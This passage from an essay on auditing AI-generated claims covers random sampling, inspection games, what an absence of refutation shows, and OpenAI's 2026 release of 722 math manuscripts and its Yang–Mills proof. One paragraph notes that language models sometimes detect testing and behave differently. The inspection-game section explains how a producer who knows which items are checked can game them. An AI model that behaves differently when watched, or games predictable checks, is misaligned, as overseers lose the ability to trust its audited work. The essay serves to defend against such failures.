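Even from a perfect audit, staff can learn little about claims that had no chance of being selected. This problem is most obvious when the producer picks the claims to be audited, which he may do innocently by sending the results he is proudest of. A release can also be a selection from a much larger output. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before it published the 722 manuscripts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

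Gaps in the numbering of the claims, or a log that records more completed tasks than the file contains, may be signs that the producer handed over only a selection. The staff can prevent this by asking for the complete list first and then drawing the sample themselves. If the producer will hand over only a selection, the bound applies to that selection and not to the system's work in general.

The model may also change after the audit. Suppose the staff draw their 60 claims when 600 of the 1,000 have arrived, and the developer then releases a new version that produces the other 400. If the audit finds no errors in the 60, up to 27 of the first 600 claims could still be false, and the sample sets no limit on how many of the other 400 are false. The wording of the later claims may not reveal the change, so the staff should record which version produced each claim. When the version changes,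 they should start a new batch and draw a new sample. Repeating some earlier tasks with the new version can give a quick warning if it does much worse, but good results on old tasks can't replace the new sample.

### When the source knows what will be inspected

A producer who knows which claims the staff will audit can be careful with those and neglect the rest. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which one player decides whether to follow the rules and the other decides whether to spend resources on an inspection.

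Suppose that proper care adds 0.2 working days to the producer's work on each claim, and that he loses five days for each false claim he is caught with. To keep the example simple, assume that a claim produced without care is always false. If the staff audit 6% of the claims at random and recognise every error, he loses an average of 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 days per careless claim. That is more than the 0.2 days he saves, so he takes care over all 1,000 claims, which adds 200 days to his work.

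If the producer finds out in advance which 60 claims the staff will audit, he can be careful with only those, which takes him just 12 days. The sample will then contain no errors even if the other 940 claims are false. No statistical correction can fix this, because the audited claims provide no information about the others. The staff have to draw the sample after the producer has delivered the whole batch and can no longer change it.

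Missed errors also weaken the incentive to be careful. If checks catch only 52% of errors, the expected penalty for carelessness falls to about 0.16 days per claim, which is less than the producer saves by cutting corners, even though it doesn't know which claims the staff will choose. The staff would have to audit at least 78 of the 1,000 claims to make care worthwhile again.

The staff's own incentives create another difficulty. If the producer is always careful, audits find nothing and the staff are tempted to stop. Once they stop, the producer has no reason to be careful. In the simplest version of this game, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both choose at random, and the producer is careless just often enough that an audit saves as much time as it takes, on average. If an audit takes half a day and finding a false claim saves 20 days, the producer is careless with 2.5% of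 the claims. Raising the penalty lets the staff deter carelessness with fewer audits but doesn't lower this figure.

Reviewers can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. If they recognise every error in the items they audit, announcing that they will audit 5% of every batch is enough to make care the better choice for the producer, provided the producer believes the audits will continue after a long run of clean results. Reviewers should announce the rate but keep secret which items they will audit.

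Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently from how they do in ordinary use, even without the threat of a penalty. A good score on a separate set of test questions is therefore weaker evidence than a clean random sample of work the system has already done for the company. That sample is chosen after the work is done, so the system could not have treated the audited claims differently from the rest.

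Checks can also mislead when the producer can predict them. Suppose he learns that the staff always search the files for each reported number but never ask which run produced it. He could then tune the system until all its numbers appear in the files, and numbers attributed to the wrong run would still pass. If the staff also trace a few randomly chosen numbers back to the original data, he can't count on those errors going unnoticed.

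## What it shows that nobody has refuted a claim

Suppose the staff have used claim 417 for six months and nobody has found anything wrong with it. An engineer has reason to be surer of the claim than she was on the first day only if somebody would probably have noticed a mistake by now.

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011). Suppose a man hears a rumour that the main bridge in his city has collapsed. He has followed the local news all day without seeing any mention of it, so he concludes that the rumour is false. On Goldberg's account, this is reasonable if a source that covers such events would probably discover and report a collapse, if enough time has passed for a report to appear, and if the man would have come across it. If he had slept all day, hearing nothing would not count against the rumour.

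The engineer can treat the lack of a refutation as evidence for a claim only if somebody was likely to find a refutation if the claim was false, and she would have heard about it. People notice a collapsed bridge without checking for one, but they may not notice a wrong figure for memory use.

### How much silence adds

Let *p* be the probability that a claim was true before anyone had a chance to refute it, and *r* the probability that, if it was false, somebody would have refuted it by now and the staff would have heard. If nobody ever "refutes" a true claim by mistake, the probability that an unrefuted claim is true is

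*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

Of 1,000 claims with *p* = 0.9, about 900 are true and 100 are false. If *r* is 0.9, people refute 90 of the false claims, and 900 of the 910 unrefuted claims are true, or 98.9%. If *r* is 0.1, people refute only ten, and 900 of the 990 unrefuted claims are true, or 90.9%, so six months without a refutation raises the engineer's confidence by less than one percentage point.

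The formula also gives the smallest *r* at which the lack of a refutation justifies using a claim. With the earlier acceptance threshold of 95.2% and *p* = 0.9, *r* must be at least 0.55, which means people must find more than half of the false claims.

The value of *r* is easy to overestimate because several things have to happen before a false claim is refuted. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone reads the claim closely, a 50% chance that the reader recognises the error, an 80% chance that she reports it, and a 90% chance that her report reaches the staff. Each of these probabilities is at least 50%, but multiplied together they give an *r* of only 0.18. The absence of a refutation then raises the probability that the claim is true from 90% to 91.6%.

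### What makes a refutation likely

The lack of a refutation supports a claim only if people able to check the claim have read it. Nobody outside the company has seen claim 417, so it means nothing that no outside computer scientist has refuted it. Publication helps only if specialists can follow the text. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's October results and tried to read the paper. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. If other experts give up too, an error in that paper could go unnoticed for years.

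Readers also need a reason to check. Rivals and sceptics will examine a famous conjecture, but a minor lemma may go unchecked. Using a claim can expose an error in it, but only if the error makes the later work visibly fail. For example, people can discover that a figure for memory use is wrong when a program runs out of memory. A false lemma may cause no visible failure, because it makes later theorems easier to prove.

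Accepting claims by default can remove the reason to check them. If 100 people use a claim and each assumes that the other 99 would have noticed a mistake, perhaps none of them checks. The lack of a refutation then seems like strong evidence because so many people have used the claim, even though *r* is close to zero.

The lack of a refutation becomes stronger evidence over time only if someone is reading the claim. If readers have a 5% chance of exposing a false claim each month, *r* reaches 46% after a year. But if half of the false claims have no readers, *r* can never exceed 50% for a claim about which the staff know nothing more. With *p* = 0.9, the probability that such a claim is true then never exceeds 94.7%, which is below the threshold of 95.2%, however long the staff wait.

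Finally, anyone who finds an error needs somewhere to report it, and users need to see the report. If an engineer corrects a number only in her own copy of a spreadsheet, everyone else still has the wrong number.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives two examples of errors that repeated AI checks missed, which should make the staff cautious about relying on such checks. Twelve rounds of AI checks with three leading models found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 55 years. OSVerify, another AI checking tool, then found an error that affected three places. In a second manuscript, GPT-6 Pro had repaired a proof and three further AI reviews had found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

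If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 30% chance of catching the Manin error, all twelve would have missed it only 1.4% of the time. The rounds probably shared a weakness, or each had a much lower detection rate than 30%. Two case studies can't show which explanation is right, and a tool's successes are more likely to become case studies than its failures. But these two do show that twelve checks that find no error can be much weaker evidence of correctness than a simple calculation suggests.

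### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 tested default acceptance on a large scale. It contained 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

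OpenAI said that its results were at different stages of verification and that some without a Lean formalisation might contain errors, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A company representative said about half the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch. OpenAI welcomed outside review and promised to withdraw any manuscript it could not repair.

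Estimates of the formalised share differ. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts it at about 42% of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says 127 of the solved problems had Lean code, which is 34% of 372. OpenAI has been adding formalisations, so the lower figure may be older, or the two may count different things.

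The first withdrawals came within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it had withdrawn the manuscript with the sign error mentioned earlier and two others that used the faulty construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to Infobae, it repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and updated a citation.

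Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said an internal audit discovered the problems. A second article by Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts detected the error after publication. The announcement, as Retraction Watch describes it, gives the cause and the affected papers but doesn't settle who found the error. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff and outside readers noticed the same mistake. The answer affects what the episode implies about *r*. If outsiders found a sign error in a day, prominent manuscripts have attentive readers. If an internal audit found it, the withdrawals are evidence about OpenAI's checking but provide little evidence about anyone else's.

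Mathematicians disagreed about the release, but less about its correctness than the headlines suggest. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the result on the Riemann zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard, quoted by Infobae, saw the start of a new era. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

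The number theorist Kevin Buzzard provides the most useful figures for estimating *r*. Infobae reports that he looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven of interest, and noted that only one had a Lean verification. If a specialist sees no reason to study the other 23, perhaps nobody will audit them, and their claims could remain unrefuted indefinitely whether or not they are true.

Outsiders cannot check some statements about the release. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland replied in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Only OpenAI knows how many attempts came before each published proof, so *r* is near zero for the single-prompt claim.

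### Why 17 faults are not an error rate

Of the 722 manuscripts, 3 (0.4%) were withdrawn and 17 (2.4%) were either withdrawn or revised. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be higher, because the 722 include manuscripts that nobody examined. If thorough audits had covered only 100 manuscripts, the same 17 faults would mean that 17% of the audited manuscripts were faulty.

The number of faulty manuscripts is roughly the number found divided by *r*, here the share of faults that people have found so far:

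| Share of faults found so far | Faulty manuscripts implied by 3 found | Faulty manuscripts implied by 17 found |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 (0.5%) | 19 (2.6%) |
| 50% | 6 (0.8%) | 34 (4.7%) |
| 10% | 30 (4.2%) | 170 (23.5%) |

Nobody has measured the share, so any row of the table could be right. The first day's corrections are especially hard to interpret because outsiders had so little time to read anything.

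The two counts also mix different faults. All three withdrawals go back to one sign error. Some of the 14 revisions repaired proofs, but a manuscript revised to update a citation may contain no false theorem. Both totals date from the first days after the release. OpenAI's research lead Dan Roberts has said that the company will keep posting corrections, and according to Techno-Science, the repository keeps a history of corrections and removals. A count for December should come from that history, not from October's news reports.

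A closer search can produce a very different count. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. We can't add the 11 to the 17, because not all of them are from the October release. For example, one concerned planar unit distances, and according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company had already shared a result on that problem in May. The 11 are not a random sample either, and their main conclusions survived revision. Still, it would be rash to assume that a proof has no mistakes because nobody has published a correction.

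International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the 722 manuscripts are the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. This is another reason for caution, because a false proof of a famous conjecture looks as significant as a true one, so selecting for significance doesn't remove it. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing false proof for just 1% of the other 3,600. Then 36 of its 436 apparent solutions, or 8.3%, are false. A list of the problems that the model failed to solve would help outsiders judge this risk. Sutherland, quoted by Infobae, wants OpenAI to publish those problems too because open science works that way.

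### The missing audit

A random audit could replace the guess about *r* with an upper bound. It should sample families instead of manuscripts, because manuscripts in one family can share an argument and be refuted by the same error. The design effect measures this clustering. Each family then counts once, however many manuscripts it contains.

To find out how reliable the model's output was, the auditors should sample the release as it stood on 6 October. Earlier versions stay public, according to Free Press Journal. Someone who only wants to use the results should sample the current versions, which ought to contain fewer errors. A low error rate after months of corrections would not show that the model's next batch will be equally good.

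They must also decide whether an error means a false theorem or an invalid proof. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed 26 errors in proofs by an AI system, and the system then produced acceptable proofs in all 26 cases. So a theorem may be true even if its proof is invalid. But at least some of those theorems already had textbook proofs, whereas nobody knows in advance whether an open problem's proof can be repaired. For the October release, it seems best to count a family as faulty if the published argument does not prove its main result and a specialist cannot routinely fix it.

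The same study combined two kinds of check that the audit needs. The experts reviewed all 29 proofs that an AI judge had flagged and found that three were correct. They also reviewed a random 18 of the 371 proofs in one of the classes that the judge had not marked as errors. Only the second check can reveal errors that the judge missed, but the sample is small. Even if all 18 proofs were correct, the error rate in that class could be as high as 15%.

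Formalised and unformalised results need separate samples because they tend to fail in different ways. For an unformalised result, the auditor has to follow the proof. For a formalised one, Lean has already checked the logic, so the main job is to check that the Lean statement matches the English one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 Lean statements that people had written and reviewed. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The project fixed the problems it found before releasing the data. People translated these statements, so the share with mistakes may differ for OpenAI's model.

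If 42% of the 372 families have a formalised main result, there are about 156 formalised families and 216 others. Random samples with no faults would give these limits:

| Families audited in the group, all clean | Most faulty families among 216 unformalised | Most faulty families among 156 formalised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 (13%) | 20 (13%) |
| 40 | 14 (6%) | 9 (6%) |
| 60 | 9 (4%) | 6 (4%) |
| 100 | 4 (2%) | 2 (1%) |

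*Each limit holds at 95% confidence for its own group and assumes that the auditors recognise every fault.*

Finding one fault among 60 unformalised families would raise that group's limit from nine to 14, including the fault found. The limits cover only principal results, so companion papers and consequences would need their own audit.

Checking the proofs would take a lot of expert time. First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each solution, but many of OpenAI's manuscripts run to over 100 pages. If an unformalised family takes ten days of expert time, 60 families take 600 days. Comparing a formalised statement with its English version might take half a day, or 30 days for 60 statements. This is a good reason to audit the formalised group first, and for OpenAI to pay for auditing the rest.

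Ordinary reading can't replace the audit. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas, constructions and methods that other mathematicians might reuse. The study corrected some statements, hypotheses and counts, but Xie did not set out to certify the proofs, so the lack of an objection to a proof there is only weak evidence that it is correct. The study does show a benefit of early release, since a construction can be worth studying before anyone knows whether the theorem holds.

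### The opposite default: Yang–Mills

OpenAI treated its next big result differently. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense, but gave the 1,147-page argument only to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. The committee said it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof, according to Hindustan Times.

Nobody outside could then find a mistake in the proof, so *r* was zero for outside readers and the formula reduces to *p*. Two weeks without a refutation therefore gave the public no more reason to believe the theorem than it had on the day of the announcement.

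On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee's members had checked whether the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, and that they published the code, about a million lines. They did not publish the written proof, which they said "we do not claim to fully understand". So they had audited the link between the code and the theorem, but not the prose. That distinction matters to anyone who wants to use a step of the argument, given the earlier mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code.

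Objections soon followed publication. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. He also noted that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive explanations of the proof from it. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, was more favourable and called the proof a "very important milestone". They disagree about how much the theorem achieves, which outsiders could hardly debate when they had only a press release.

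The committee released the written proof about a month after the announcement, citing the controversy over its decision. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit complains that the delay left misleading claims unchallenged. The committee defended the delay by saying that it had not asked for the claim and thought it had a duty to check something so important before distributing it. A commenter on Woit's post answered that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so the committee was withholding only the means of testing it.

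The commenter has the better argument. Someone who rejects claims until they are verified keeps both the claim and its proof out of use. OpenAI instead announced the claim without releasing the proof, which removed the main advantage of each policy because readers could come to believe the result but couldn't correct it.

Holding back both would at least be defensible. Five people who check a proof once can save hundreds of others from studying a bad one, and a false result cannot spread before anyone has heard of it. OpenAI did this for over five weeks. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes its statement that the model produced the written proof on 9 September and that the company waited for the Lean formalisation, which it finished on 16 October. The drawback was that no outsider could use or criticise the work during that time.

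The October release let other people start finding errors and reusing ideas immediately, but it also left them to do the sorting. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long. Two of the withdrawn papers had used a faulty construction from the same release, and an outside mathematician could have used it too. Alex Townsend of Cornell would have preferred OpenAI to announce the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have spared readers some of this work but delayed more than half of the results.

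Much of the conflict disappears if publishing the evidence and accepting the claim are separate decisions. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians called for the Yang–Mills details to be released immediately, which would not have obliged anyone to believe the theorem. A producer can publish a proof on the first day and state that nobody has audited it, and each reader can then decide how much checking to require before accepting it.

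### Keeping an accepted batch in order

Staff who accept claims by default need to find out when one is refuted and remove whatever depended on it. OpenAI could withdraw the two dependent manuscripts along with the faulty one because it knew they used the same construction. A company whose engineers copy numbers from one report to another may not know which reports contain a wrong number.

The staff can prevent this by recording, whenever they add a claim, which earlier claims it uses. Suppose claim 80 uses claim 12, claim 417 uses claim 80, and a hardware order relies on claim 417. If claim 12 is refuted, the staff can use the record to trace its effects through claims 80 and 417 to the order. Keeping the record takes about one minute per claim, or two working days for the whole batch. Without it, somebody would have to look through the other claims each time one was refuted, which would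 take about 20 days at ten minutes per claim.

The record should also show whether a claim needs all of its supports or only one. A proof that uses two lemmas fails if either lemma is wrong. If the theorem has a second, separate proof, it is still proved unless that proof uses the same faulty lemma. Alternative proofs from the same AI system may well share a lemma, so the staff should list the supports of each proof separately. For published work, they should also note the version, since old versions of a corrected manuscript can stay online.

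When a claim is refuted, the staff should immediately suspend the claims that depend on it. They should not mark those claims false, since any of them may become usable again if someone repairs the argument or finds another. People who have already acted on a suspended claim also need to be told, so the record should include decisions, such as the hardware order, and who made them.

The staff also have to decide how many errors will end the default for the whole batch. They should do so before any errors appear, because people who already depend on a batch can always find a reason to excuse one more. Suppose they regard ten false claims in 1,000 as tolerable and 50 as too many, and expect each false claim to have a 20% chance of being exposed by ordinary use within a year. If errors come to light independently, a rule that ends the default at the fifth error has about a 3% chance of wrongly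 ending it within the year for a batch with ten false claims, and about a 2% chance of failing to end it for a batch with 50.

Staff should count separate mistakes, so OpenAI's sign error would count as one, not three. Some mistakes should end the default for a group of claims immediately, whatever the count. If staff see from the log that the system never opened the file behind 200 averages, they should not wait for four more errors before ending the default for those averages. After the fifth error, staff should not rely on any unaudited claim in the batch until a new random sample has passed.

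This rule depends on the 20% estimate. If ordinary use exposes each false claim with a probability of only 5%, the batch with 50 false claims will stay below five known errors about 90% of the time, so the staff will keep using it. They can test the estimate by auditing a few randomly chosen claims that have been in use for a year. If those audits keep finding unreported errors, people are not noticing mistakes in ordinary use, and the staff should stop treating a lack of reported errors as evidence that the batch is reliable.
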